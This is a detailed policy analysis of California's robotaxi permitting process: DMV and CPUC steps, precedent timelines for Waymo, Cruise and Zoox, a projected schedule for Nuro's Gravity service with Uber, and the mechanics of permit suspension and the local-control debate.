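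| Cruise | Formerly | Oct 2020 | 30 Sept 2021 | By Feb 2022 | June 2021 | 28 Feb 2022 | 2 June 2022 |
| Zoox | Yes | Sept 2020 | Between 30 July and 5 Nov 2026 | Dec 2018 | By Feb 2024 | Skipped | None known |
| Tesla | Yes | None | None | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Nuro | Yes | Apr 2020 for delivery; spring 2026 for the Gravity | 2020 for delivery; none known for the Gravity | 7 May 2026 | None known | None known | None known |

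Cruise's permits no longer have any effect, because the state suspended them in 2023.

Two of Zoox's permit dates are inferences. CPUC records show that its pilot permit expired on 21 December 2024, and these permits last three years, so the original most likely dates from December 2018, two terms earlier. Quartz (2026) reported on 30 July that Zoox still needed a DMV deployment permit, and the California DMV had added the company to its list by 5 November, so that permit was probably issued between those dates.

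Waymo and Cruise succeeded, so their dates probably make the process look faster than it is for most applicants. Zoox, AutoX and Pony.ai had already joined the Drivered Pilot when Waymo did in 2019, according to Hawkins in *Waymo self driving cars passengers permit california pick up*. Seven years later, none of those three is known to have a CPUC permit to charge fares.

A company can keep a driverless testing permit for a long time without getting any closer to a taxi service. The limits on WeRide's driverless testing, for example, have not changed since March 2025, and the company is not on the CPUC list of carriers with self-driving permits, although that list is out of date.

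### Waymo's route

Waymo received California's first driverless testing permit in October 2018 and left it unused for well over a year. In April 2020 its fully driverless cars were still running only in Arizona, techyes reported. By then the company had also joined the CPUC's Drivered Pilot, where it at first carried only employees and guests.

On 30 September 2021 the DMV gave Waymo a deployment permit for commercial service with a safety driver. The CPUC issued the matching Drivered Deployment permit on 28 February 2022, and Waymo began charging for rides in San Francisco in March.

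Waymo could therefore charge for rides with a safety driver before it could offer the public free rides without one. It received its permissions for driverless service within a single week in November 2022. The DMV cleared Waymo to deploy without a safety driver, and the CPUC admitted it to the Driverless Pilot, according to TechYes' *Waymo provide fully driverless rides san francisco california* (2022).

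Waymo filed its Tier 3 advice letter on 12 December 2022, at most 29 days after the DMV's clearance, which is slightly less than the required 30 days of driving. The commission presumably counted the 30 days from the September 2021 permit.

This is the best precedent for the argument that Nuro's 30 days began with its 2020 delivery permit. It is not a close match, because Waymo's 2021 permit was for a passenger service and Waymo applied before the CPUC published the staff guide that weakens Nuro's argument.

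CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144* (2023) recommended approval because Waymo had submitted a complete application and a passenger safety plan that reasonably addressed its proposed service. The draft is dated 29 June 2023, most likely the date of the meeting staff prepared it for. The commissioners adopted the resolution on 10 August, 241 days after Waymo filed. Waymo could then charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County.

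Six days later, San Francisco's transport and planning agencies asked the commission to suspend the approval, and in September they applied for a rehearing. The commission later modified the resolution, but it says the authorisation has withstood legal challenge.

Since then Waymo has grown through Tier 2 letters, which staff can approve. The CPUC gives these dates:

| Letter | What it added | DMV approval | Filed | Staff approval | Days from filing to approval |
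|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 2 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 Jan 2024 | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 42 |
| 3 | More of the Peninsula and San Jose | 17 Mar 2025 | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| 4 | More of Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai vehicle | 21 Nov 2025 | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 198 |

Several opponents of the second letter asked the commissioners to review the staff's decision, and the commissioners upheld it on 20 June 2024. Waymo did not have to wait for the ruling, because a letter that staff have approved stays in effect during such a review. Even so, it did not open its Los Angeles service to everyone until November 2024 (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*).

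The fourth letter took almost four times as long as the third. It added a new vehicle and covered a much larger area, 18 counties from Sonoma to San Diego according to Electrek, though the state has barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways since November. Waymo filed the letter just over a month after a power cut in San Francisco stranded many of its cars.

Staff first extended their review to 27 June and then to 25 September. On 1 May they asked for more information, which Waymo supplied on 15 May in a supplement to the letter. Nobody protested the supplement by the 28 May deadline, but staff took another 78 days to approve it. Outside opposition therefore explains only part of the delay.

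### Why Cruise got there first

Cruise received its driverless testing permit two years after Waymo but won approval for paid driverless rides 14 months earlier. Cruise asked for less than Waymo, and its DMV deployment permit allowed only low-speed driving at night. But the permit covered cars without a safety driver from the start, so Cruise did not need the further clearance that Waymo got in November 2022.

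Cruise filed its Tier 3 letter on 5 November 2021, 36 days after the DMV granted the permit. The commissioners approved it 209 days later, on 2 June 2022. Meanwhile, Cruise could keep testing at any hour, with or without passengers, as a company spokesperson explained in TechYes' *Cruise waymo california dmv autonomous vehicle permit*.

Nuro could copy this approach by asking the DMV for a small first area, such as Palo Alto and Mountain View, and continuing to test in the rest of its two counties. It would then need to build up miles in fewer places and could write a simpler safety case. There is less reason to expect a faster decision from the CPUC, which took almost seven months to decide on Cruise's service even though the service ran only at night.

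On 16 December 2022, Cruise asked to expand the service. The commissioners approved the request 237 days later, on 10 August 2023, in Resolution TL-19145. They approved Waymo's first letter the same day.

### Zoox and the missing steering wheel

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat. It cannot carry a safety driver in the usual way, so a Drivered Deployment permit would be useful to Zoox only if it started a service with another vehicle. Zoox also needs permission for the design from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, because some federal standards assume a car has a human driver.

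In August 2025, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations. The agency had expanded its exemption programme that April to include American-built vehicles, and Zoox's were the first to be exempted under the change. A broader exemption that lets Zoox charge for rides runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, according to the Federal Register (2026). Zoox has since introduced fares in Las Vegas.

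Zoox might not need to renew its exemption. NHTSA plans to rewrite several standards that cause problems for vehicles like Zoox's, including those on controls, mirrors and sun visors, and expects that this may make individual exemptions unnecessary.

California's rules for hired cars caused similar but smaller problems. The CPUC requires a 19-point inspection that includes the windscreen wipers, rear-view mirror, speedometer and front-seat adjuster. Zoox's vehicle has none of these, so the company had to ask for an exemption. It asked again in a letter to the commission (Zoox, 2025) after it received the federal demonstration exemption. The commission's proposed decision of September 2026 would make such requests unnecessary for equipment that state and federal law do not require.

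Zoox also uses manufacturer's plates in the pilot, as Nuro does, under an exemption that CPUC (2025) granted in February of that year.

In California, Zoox has DMV deployment authority and the CPUC's two pilot permits, which run until December 2027. It is not known to hold or have applied for a permit to charge fares. Its San Francisco rides were still free in September, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). In late November it began carrying employees and their families and friends in Santa Monica, and it plans to open a waiting list for Los Angeles in 2027.

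Zoox's timeline is the most useful one for predicting Nuro's. Suppose the DMV approved Zoox's deployment on 31 July, the earliest plausible date, and Zoox filed a Tier 3 letter 30 days later. If the commission moved as fast as it did for Cruise, it would vote on 27 March 2027. Zoox already has the DMV approval that Nuro still needs, yet on this schedule it could only just start charging fares by the end of the quarter in which Nuro's partners hope to launch.

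### How Tesla charges fares without these permits

Tesla holds only the ordinary DMV testing permit, in the name of Tesla Robotaxi LLC, and is not on the DMV's November lists for driverless testing or deployment. In spring 2026 a DMV spokesperson told InsideEVs that the department had received no new application from Tesla for driverless testing. Tesla may have applied since.

Tesla's Bay Area service runs under an ordinary charter-party licence, with a human in the driver's seat. Tesla (2026), a filing in the CPUC's review of robotaxi rules, describes the cars' driver-assistance system as "Level 2". At that level the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to supervise it and decide when to use it. Under Section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, a car with such a system is not an autonomous vehicle if the system cannot drive it without a human's active control or monitoring.

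Tesla can therefore charge for a ride in a car that steers itself most of the way. Nuro cannot charge for a ride in a Gravity, even with a trained safety driver, because its system can operate without a driver and so falls under stricter rules.

Uber almost certainly could not start charging fares sooner by putting drivers in the Gravitys and calling Nuro's system driver assistance. The legal definition depends on what the car can do, and Nuro has already told the DMV that the Gravity can drive itself with no one in the driver's seat.

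Tesla would struggle to persuade the DMV to count its carrier cars' miles with passengers towards the 50,000 needed for driverless testing, because it tells the CPUC that those cars are not autonomous. It would have to drive the 50,000 miles in its DMV test programme.

The dispute over where driver assistance ends is unresolved. Waymo wants the CPUC to stop carriers from marketing Level 2 services as "robotaxi" or "self-driving", and to require them to get each passenger's consent before the trip. Tesla accepts that companies should tell customers in advance that a driver may use Level 2 technology, but opposes requiring them to obtain consent again before each ride. It also says existing law already prohibits misleading advertisements.

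### How Nuro compares

The Gravity keeps its driver's controls, which makes it closer to the cars Waymo and Cruise used than to Zoox's. Nuro can therefore offer rides with a safety driver if the driverless permits come late, an option Zoox does not have.

Alphabet owns Waymo, Amazon owns Zoox and General Motors owned Cruise, so all three could seek the CPUC's exemption for cars that belong to a parent company. Uber is not Nuro's parent, and its 11.5% stake in Lucid, which Electrek reported in May, does not help because Lucid is not the carrier.

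**Order of steps.** Waymo and Cruise each held all four kinds of CPUC permit. The Gravity's partners have announced rides for employees, followed by a paid driverless service for the public. Taken literally, this plan skips free driverless rides for the public and paid rides with a safety driver. The rules allow this, but Nuro would have less experience looking after passengers when it writes its passenger safety plan. When Waymo filed its Tier 3 letter, it could draw on nine months of paid service in San Francisco, although with safety drivers.

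The partners plan to move through the steps much faster than any other company has. The table shows the months between steps, using an assumed date of 31 March 2027 for Nuro's paid driverless launch and counting Zoox's months up to early December 2026.

| Interval before permission to charge for driverless rides | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro's target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| From the DMV driverless testing permit | 57 months | 20 months | 74 so far | 11 months, counting from the Gravity's approval |
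| From the CPUC Drivered Pilot permit | 49 months | Not known | 95 so far | 11 months |
| From DMV approval to deploy without a driver | 9 months | 8 months | 4 at most so far | No approval known |

The comparison is a little unfair to Nuro. Part of Waymo's wait was for the state to write the rules, since the CPUC didn't create the permits for charging fares until November 2020. Nuro had also been running driverless delivery robots long before it worked on the Gravity. But Cruise started its driverless tests just before the fare rules came out, chose easy streets and hours, and still took almost twice as long as the partners have allowed themselves.

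The bottom row matters most for the launch. Both successful applicants waited at least eight months between the DMV's approval and the CPUC's, but less than four months remain before the end of March.

### A calendar for the first quarter of 2027

The CPUC has published filing and decision dates for the three advice letters that went to a vote as new applications or expansions (Cruise's two and Waymo's first). Using the time each letter took from filing to decision, the table shows when Nuro would get a decision if it filed at the start or end of December 2026. It also shows the last day Nuro could have filed to get a decision by 31 March 2027.

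Two faster cases are hypothetical. In one, staff finish their review in 42 days, as they did for Waymo's second letter, and the commissioners vote 30 days later. In the other, the process takes the shortest time the law allows.

| Speed of the CPUC's decision | Days from filing to vote | If filed on 7 Dec 2026 | If filed on 31 Dec 2026 | Latest filing for a vote by 31 Mar 2027 |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
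| Cruise's first letter | 209 | 4 July 2027 | 28 July 2027 | 3 Sept 2026 |
| Cruise's expansion | 237 | 1 Aug 2027 | 25 Aug 2027 | 6 Aug 2026 |
| Waymo's first letter | 241 | 5 Aug 2027 | 29 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2026 |
| Fast staff review (hypothetical) | 72 | 17 Feb 2027 | 13 Mar 2027 | 18 Jan 2027 |
| Legal minimum | 50 | 26 Jan 2027 | 19 Feb 2027 | 9 Feb 2027 |

The vote would take place at a commission meeting, so each result could slip by days or weeks. The three precedents provide only two separate tests of the commission's speed, because the commissioners decided on Waymo's letter and Cruise's expansion at the same meeting and San Francisco opposed both.

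Even if the commission matched its fastest time, Nuro would have had to file by 3 September 2026. Nuro had not yet started testing the Gravity without a driver.

Even the December dates are optimistic, because Nuro cannot file until the DMV approves the Gravity for deployment, and no such approval is known.

The 72-day review would give the partners their best chance that isn't purely theoretical. To file by 18 January after 30 days of driving, Nuro would need the DMV's approval by 19 December. If CPUC staff let Nuro count the 30 days from its 2020 permit, the DMV could approve the Gravity as late as 18 January, with public notice by 19 December. Staff would also have to review a first application from a three-company partnership as quickly as a routine expansion by Waymo.

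More likely, the DMV would approve the Gravity around the end of March, and Nuro would file with the CPUC at the end of April, after its 30 days of driving. The commissioners would vote in late November 2027 if the review took as long as Cruise's, or in late December if it took as long as Waymo's. Paid driverless rides would begin about nine months later than the partners have planned.

The precedents are discouraging for paid rides with a safety driver too. Waymo and Cruise received their Drivered Deployment permits 151 days after the DMV granted them its own permits. At that speed, the DMV would have had to approve the Gravity by 31 October 2026 for Nuro to charge for rides by the end of March 2027. Staff might be quicker now, because those were the first permits of their kind. The 151 days may also include time before the companies applied, since it is not clear when they did. Even so,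 this option is less promising than it might seem given that it needs no commissioners' vote.

Free driverless rides, by contrast, could start by the end of the quarter. Nuro could apply for a Driverless Pilot permit on 24 December, 30 days after its driverless tests were announced. If the CPUC took 28 days, as it did for Nuro's Drivered Pilot permit, Nuro would have the new permit on 21 January. At that pace, it could apply as late as 3 March and still open by the end of the quarter. The passenger safety plan might add some time, but applying in December would leave enough room for that.

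### What could change the waiting time

Nuro has some advantages over the early applicants. The commission has already decided not to use these letters to reconsider local control or competition with taxis, so staff can deal quickly with protests on those grounds. Nuro can use Waymo's safety plans as examples of what the commission accepts. The proposed decision of September 2026 would keep the Tier 3 procedure, so Nuro should not have to learn a new one.

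The commission has not become faster with experience so far, though. Waymo's first letter took 32 days longer than Cruise's, despite the precedent. The Tier 2 reviews went from 42 days to 54 and then 198, even though the staff knew the company's service well.

Staff are likely to ask Nuro the same questions they put to Waymo about children riding alone and disruptions to the whole fleet. Waymo took 107 days from filing to complete its answer on those subjects. During the power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests for remote help than its staff could handle, as Tesla pointed out in its filing. Nuro could save time by explaining in its first letter how many cars its staff could help at once and what the others would do while they waited.

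The DMV stage is harder now than it was for Waymo and Cruise, because the April 2026 rules, according to Automotive Fleet, require a safety case and set mileage minimums. The DMV has little experience judging safety cases under these rules.

The partnership is probably the greatest risk at the CPUC. One valid ground for protest is that a request is already pending in a formal commission proceeding. The commission's current rulemaking covers partnerships between self-driving operators and other carriers, so San Francisco or a drivers' union could argue that the commission should settle those rules before it approves Nuro's service. Opponents of Waymo and Cruise could not raise that objection.

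Nuro would have a good reply to the protest if it leased every car from Uber and took full responsibility for passenger support, because it would then be asking for much the same authority Waymo already has. The protest would be much stronger if Nuro asked for an exemption to use Uber's cars without a lease, or left passenger support largely to Uber. Staff would then have good reason to take longer than they did over Waymo's application.

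## How permits are cut back, and who should decide

California can narrow, pause or cancel a robotaxi company's permits after granting them. The DMV suspended Cruise in October 2023 and barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. Cities, transit agencies and drivers' unions want a say before a service starts, while the companies want the state to keep control and approve services faster.

### Restriction, suspension and revocation

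A restriction narrows what a company may do under a permit, for example by excluding freeways. A suspension stops everything the permit allows until the DMV reinstates it. A revocation ends the permit.

The DMV listed its legal grounds when it suspended Cruise. It could suspend or revoke a deployment permit if the cars' performance showed they were unsafe for the public, or if the manufacturer had misrepresented safety information. It could do the same to a testing permit if something the company did or failed to do made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public. The DMV had to act immediately if the safety of people on the road required it. The same grounds applied to suspension and revocation, so the choice between them was largely a matter of judgement. The DMV may have changed the wording when it rewrote its rules in April 2026.

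The new rules also brought what Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* calls "new enforcement requirements". The DMV can now restrict fleet size, area, speed or weather conditions, for example, instead of suspending a whole permit. It obtained a similar restriction in August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, when Cruise agreed at its request to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

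| DMV action | Ground | Example | Effect on CPUC authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | In Waymo's case, an "imminent hazard to public safety" | Waymo on freeways, 2026 | No automatic suspension, but the carrier cannot use the excluded roads |
| Suspension | Unsafe cars, misrepresentation or unreasonable risk | Cruise, 2023 | Automatic suspension |
| Revocation | The same grounds as suspension | Pony.ai's permit for testing with a driver, 2022 | Automatic suspension |

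Police have a much milder measure. Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, has allowed an officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law to issue its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Before that, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket.

The notice carries no fine and does not change the company's permit. It serves mainly as evidence, because the manufacturer must report it to the DMV. One illegal turn by a Gravity in Mountain View would probably have little effect on Nuro, but twenty at the same junction could give the department reason to keep the cars away from it.

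### The Cruise suspension

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still struck her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the department, Cruise showed video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. The firm did not find that they had intended to deceive anyone.

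The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits indefinitely on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and the misrepresentation. Cruise kept its permit for testing with safety drivers. It had not regained its driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Nuro's 45 mph limit offers little protection against a similar accident, because the Cruise car dragged the woman at less than 10 mph. A driverless car should usually pull out of traffic after a crash, but it first has to check whether someone is underneath it. Nuro's safety case will need to explain how a Gravity would detect a person there, and what it would do if its sensor data were inconclusive.

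The misrepresentation finding may be harder for a partnership to guard against. After a serious crash, Nuro might need braking data from Lucid and call records from Uber's support staff before it could give the DMV a full account. Nuro would be safer handing over the raw video immediately, saying what it does not yet know and correcting its account later.

Pony.ai is a closer comparison for a newcomer. In October 2021, about five months after the company received a driverless testing permit, one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont. Nobody was hurt and no other vehicle was involved, but the DMV suspended the permit the next month. In May 2022 the DMV also revoked Pony.ai's permit for testing with safety drivers, because the company had failed to monitor their records. A minor crash this winter could therefore end the Gravity's driverless tests before the planned launch,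 even if Nuro reported it properly.

### The Waymo freeway ban

Three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November 2026, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The closure was near Burlingame, in one of the two counties where the Gravity may drive itself. In another incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

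The DMV imposed the freeway ban on 11 November but did not announce it until 17 November. In an email quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective action.

The ban applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore cannot run driverless freeway trips as tests either. It may still test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it still carries passengers on city streets. The DMV's order covers only California, but Waymo chose to pause driverless freeway rides in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

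KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, adds that the company must show regulators that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. No deadline or required mileage is known. An earlier restriction followed similar incidents in May, and Waymo began restoring freeway rides in late July. The current restriction may last longer because one set of corrections has already failed.

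Waymo's defence rests partly on its crash record. Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall, but they don't resolve the DMV's objection. Most of the miles were probably driven on city streets, since Waymo only began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. The figures also count only crashes, and Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused none. A car that drives into a closure without crashing isn't counted, but the DMV has good reason to act before one hits somebody.

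Nuro has no record comparable to Waymo's. Waymo's total is about 5,400 times the 50,000 driverless miles that a first-time applicant needs for a DMV deployment permit. If the DMV questioned the Gravity's safety, Nuro would have to rely much more than Waymo on explaining the fault and demonstrating a repair.

The Gravity's speed limit already rules out normal freeway driving, so a freeway ban would hardly affect it at first. But the faults behind Waymo's ban could also appear on slower roads. Road crews close lanes on El Camino Real, a main road through both of the Gravity's approved counties, and police direct traffic on city streets.

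A restriction could also hurt Nuro more than it hurt Waymo. Waymo lost one type of road and still gives more than half a million rides a week. Uber's service is small, and it would shrink a lot if the DMV barred the Gravity from streets with a 45 mph limit or from driving at night.

Because of Waymo's ban, regulators will probably look more closely at any later request to take the Gravity onto freeways. Nuro should expect to show how the car recognises cones, flashing arrow boards and a patrol car weaving across lanes to slow traffic.

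### When the DMV suspends a permit, the CPUC follows

If the DMV suspends or revokes a permit, the CPUC authority that depends on it stops automatically, without a commission investigation or vote. Waymo could keep charging for rides on city streets in November because the DMV restricted its permits without suspending them.

For the Gravity, the consequences would depend on which DMV permit was suspended.

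| DMV permit suspended | CPUC authority that would stop | What the partners could still offer |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing permit | Driverless Pilot, if Nuro has it by then | Free rides with a safety driver |
| Testing permit (with a driver) | Most likely both pilots, because Nuro needs this permit to keep its driverless testing permit | Paid rides, if Nuro has the DMV and CPUC deployment permits |
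| Deployment permit | Both fare-charging permits, if Nuro has them | Free rides, if Nuro still has its pilot permits |

According to the CPUC, a carrier's existing authority does not change when staff "suspend" its advice letter to extend their review. A headline about a "suspended" Nuro application might therefore describe an ordinary delay.

The CPUC's older rules are unclear about how a carrier gets its authority back. For the pilots, after the DMV reinstates its permit, the commission must decide that it is safe to resume service. For the deployment programmes, the only rule on reinstatement is that the CPUC permit cannot return before the DMV's does.

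The CPUC's September 2026 proposal, known as the Track 1A decision, would set out a procedure:

1. The DMV reinstates its permit.
2. The carrier sends CPUC staff proof of the reinstatement and evidence that it has fixed the original problem.
3. If the remedy materially changes a Driverless Deployment carrier's passenger safety plan, the carrier files a Tier 2 advice letter with an updated plan.
4. Staff restore the CPUC authority, or refer the case to the commissioners if it raises a new policy question, an unresolved dispute about important facts or another matter that needs their discretion.

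Staff could probably use this procedure for a Driverless Deployment permit, the kind Uber's planned service needs, but the proposal is unclear. The proposed order refers to a carrier's "Autonomous Vehicle authorization" without excluding any programme, and the discussion expressly deals with Driverless Deployment safety plans. One of the proposal's legal conclusions mentions only the pilots and Drivered Deployment, but the order is more likely to decide the question because it contains the operative rule.

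San Francisco's transport agency and its airport wanted staff to reinstate only Drivered Pilot permits, and only when the suspension had nothing to do with safety or with misleading customers or the commission. The SEIU service workers' union wanted local agencies to approve reinstatement. Waymo wanted staff to handle all the programmes. Zoox wanted staff to handle suspensions over isolated incidents and the commissioners to handle those over systemic safety problems.

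San Francisco's rule would have sent Cruise's case to a public vote, because the suspension concerned safety and Cruise had held a driverless permit. Under the September proposal, staff could have referred the case to the commissioners but would not have had to. Staff would need a strong reason to decide such a case themselves, since the DMV and Cruise disagreed about what officials had seen.

### The Track 1A decision

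The CPUC could have voted on the Track 1A proposal as early as 8 October 2026, but it had not adopted the rules when drivers and local officials rallied outside its meeting on 29 October, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

The commissioners appear to have adopted it on 3 December. IT之家's *加州全票通过决议* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes a 5–0 vote for decision D.26-12-001, which opens airports to more driverless services. Airport access was a main subject of Track 1A, so this is almost certainly the same decision.

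The September draft would have taken effect on the day of adoption. If the commissioners kept that provision, the new reinstatement procedure is already in force, and so are the rules on pilots, new vehicle platforms and cars owned by a carrier's parent company, unless they changed those rules.

The only reported change concerns airports. The September draft required staff to approve driverless airport service in writing. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？*, an AI-generated article by 洗车日 (2026), describes a process in which a permitted carrier gets the airport's consent and notifies the CPUC by email, with no further approval.

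The article may have confused the rules for driverless services with those for services with a safety driver. For services with a safety driver, the September draft already let a carrier start as soon as it had sent staff the airport's permission. Nuro should not assume that driverless airport trips now work the same way.

Tesla has served San Jose's airport since October 2025 and did not need the new rules to do so, because its cars have human drivers. Headlines about the vote nevertheless named it among the beneficiaries.

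### Do cities need a say before service starts?

The CPUC considered local approval when it created the fare-charging permits in 2020. It rejected the idea because it feared a patchwork of local rules, according to Streetsblog California's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision*. Cities have kept asking for it. Mission Local (2023) reported that all of San Francisco's supervisors opposed the expansion of Waymo and Cruise that the CPUC approved in August 2023.

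The campaign has since spread south. San Diego's city council called for more safeguards in September 2026, as Trevellyan (2026) reported in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*. Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that transport officials there renewed their call for local control in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station.

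Supporters of local control argue mainly that cities can spot problems the state misses, because they know their streets and deal with the consequences when robotaxis fail. Cruise's experience partly supports this. San Francisco officials had warned that its cars got in the way of emergency crews. Eight days after the CPUC approved Cruise's expansion, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet because one of its cars had collided with a fire engine.

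At the time of the vote, Commissioner John Reynolds, who had previously worked for Cruise, accused opponents of "anecdotal data analysis lacking sufficient rigor". The city's evidence did include many individual incidents, but the companies held much of the information needed for a more rigorous analysis. Several months of detailed incident data would have helped both sides more than further argument about anecdotes.

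The premise is weaker for other failures. San Francisco had not predicted that a Cruise car would drag someone while pulling over, and a local permit would not necessarily have revealed the fault. A city veto would also have done little about Waymo's freeway incidents, because the state runs the freeways and the highway patrol polices them. Cities are better equipped to judge fire-station exits, trolley crossings and kerb space than how driving software behaves after a crash.

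The Gravity's approved area also shows why local permits would be awkward. Santa Clara and San Mateo counties contain 35 cities and towns. If each could refuse a permit, a passenger might be able to ride from Mountain View to Palo Alto but not on to Menlo Park. The car would also have to avoid any street that briefly crossed into a city that had refused.

A city could have a say without a veto. The state could require Nuro to meet each fire department before launch, answer its concerns in writing and publish incidents by city. DMV rules already require companies to give notice of driverless tests and offer training to emergency crews, so this would add a duty to respond to concerns. It would cover much of what cities know best and keep one set of driving rules across the state.

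Drivers and their unions have a further reason to want local control, because a city council might be more willing than the CPUC to protect drivers' incomes. The commission treats competition with drivers as settled policy. At the October rally, Uber and Lyft drivers joined public-sector workers in calling for local governments to decide where robotaxis may operate. Protecting incomes is a legitimate political aim, but it is a separate argument from the claim that cities can better judge safety, since even a perfectly safe Gravity could take work from an Uber driver.

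### Would faster approval be safe?

Supporters of faster approval say that robotaxis are safer than human drivers, so delay leaves more people exposed to human error. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, sets out much of this argument in *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026). It cites an insurance industry study that found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers, and a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

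The evidence for the safety of Waymo's cars is strong, and some of it comes from outside the company. But it covers only Waymo's cars, so it cannot show that a newcomer's are equally safe. If anything, it supports a shorter process for an operator with a long record and more checks for one without, which would help Waymo and do little for Nuro.

The R Street Institute argued in September that there was "really no downside" to letting Waymo expand. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides that year, and the DMV banned them again two months later. Crash rates exclude incidents such as a blocked fire engine or a trolley held up by a stationary car, which are among the cities' main complaints.

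Whether approval is slow depends on the comparison. The R Street Institute thought the CPUC had acted "fairly rapidly by state bureaucratic standards" on Waymo's latest expansion. But according to the dates in CPUC (2026), that review took far longer than the reviews of Waymo's two previous expansions, so companies have reason to complain about the trend.

The response to the Highway 101 incident provides a better argument for granting permits quickly. The DMV banned Waymo from freeways within six days. If the state can withdraw a permission that quickly, it can be less cautious about granting one. This argument holds only if regulators learn about near misses promptly and can tell whether a repair has worked, and Waymo's return to construction zones after the May restriction suggests that they cannot always tell.

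The case for uniform rules is stronger than the case for faster approval. Uber's ordinary service already follows state rules, without a separate licence from each city, and its passengers routinely cross city boundaries. California cities still regulate taxis, which shows that local licensing can work, but a taxi driver can learn a new city's rules more easily than Nuro can validate its cars for 35 different sets.

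### What the courts and legislature could change

San Francisco also challenged Waymo's 2023 approval in court, but a California appeals court upheld the permit in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission* (2025). Courts generally review whether the commission stayed within its powers, followed the law and had enough evidence, not whether a different policy would be better.

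The ruling makes it harder for a city to stop the Gravity service by arguing that the CPUC should have given cities a veto. A city could still sue over a mistake specific to Nuro's application, such as a missing part of its safety plan. But Waymo kept operating while San Francisco's case was pending, so a lawsuit would not by itself delay Uber's launch.

The legislature could give cities more power. State senator Dave Cortese's SB 915 would have let cities regulate robotaxi services, but he withdrew it in 2024. A new bill is unlikely to affect a launch in the first quarter of 2027, because a bill passed that year would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house approved it as an urgent measure. No bill passed in 2026 is known to give cities a veto from January 2027.

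The CPUC is more likely to change the rules in time. Its rulemaking is still open, and it has yet to decide on children riding alone and on partnerships like the Gravity's. According to Chan's *Certificate of Service* (2026), Uber and Lyft also petitioned on 10 July 2026 to change General Order 157-E, which Nuro must follow as a carrier. The commission is not known to have ruled on it.

Palo Alto, Mountain View and the other cities in the test area would get their next formal chance to object if Nuro applied to charge for driverless rides. They could then protest on the limited grounds the commission allows.
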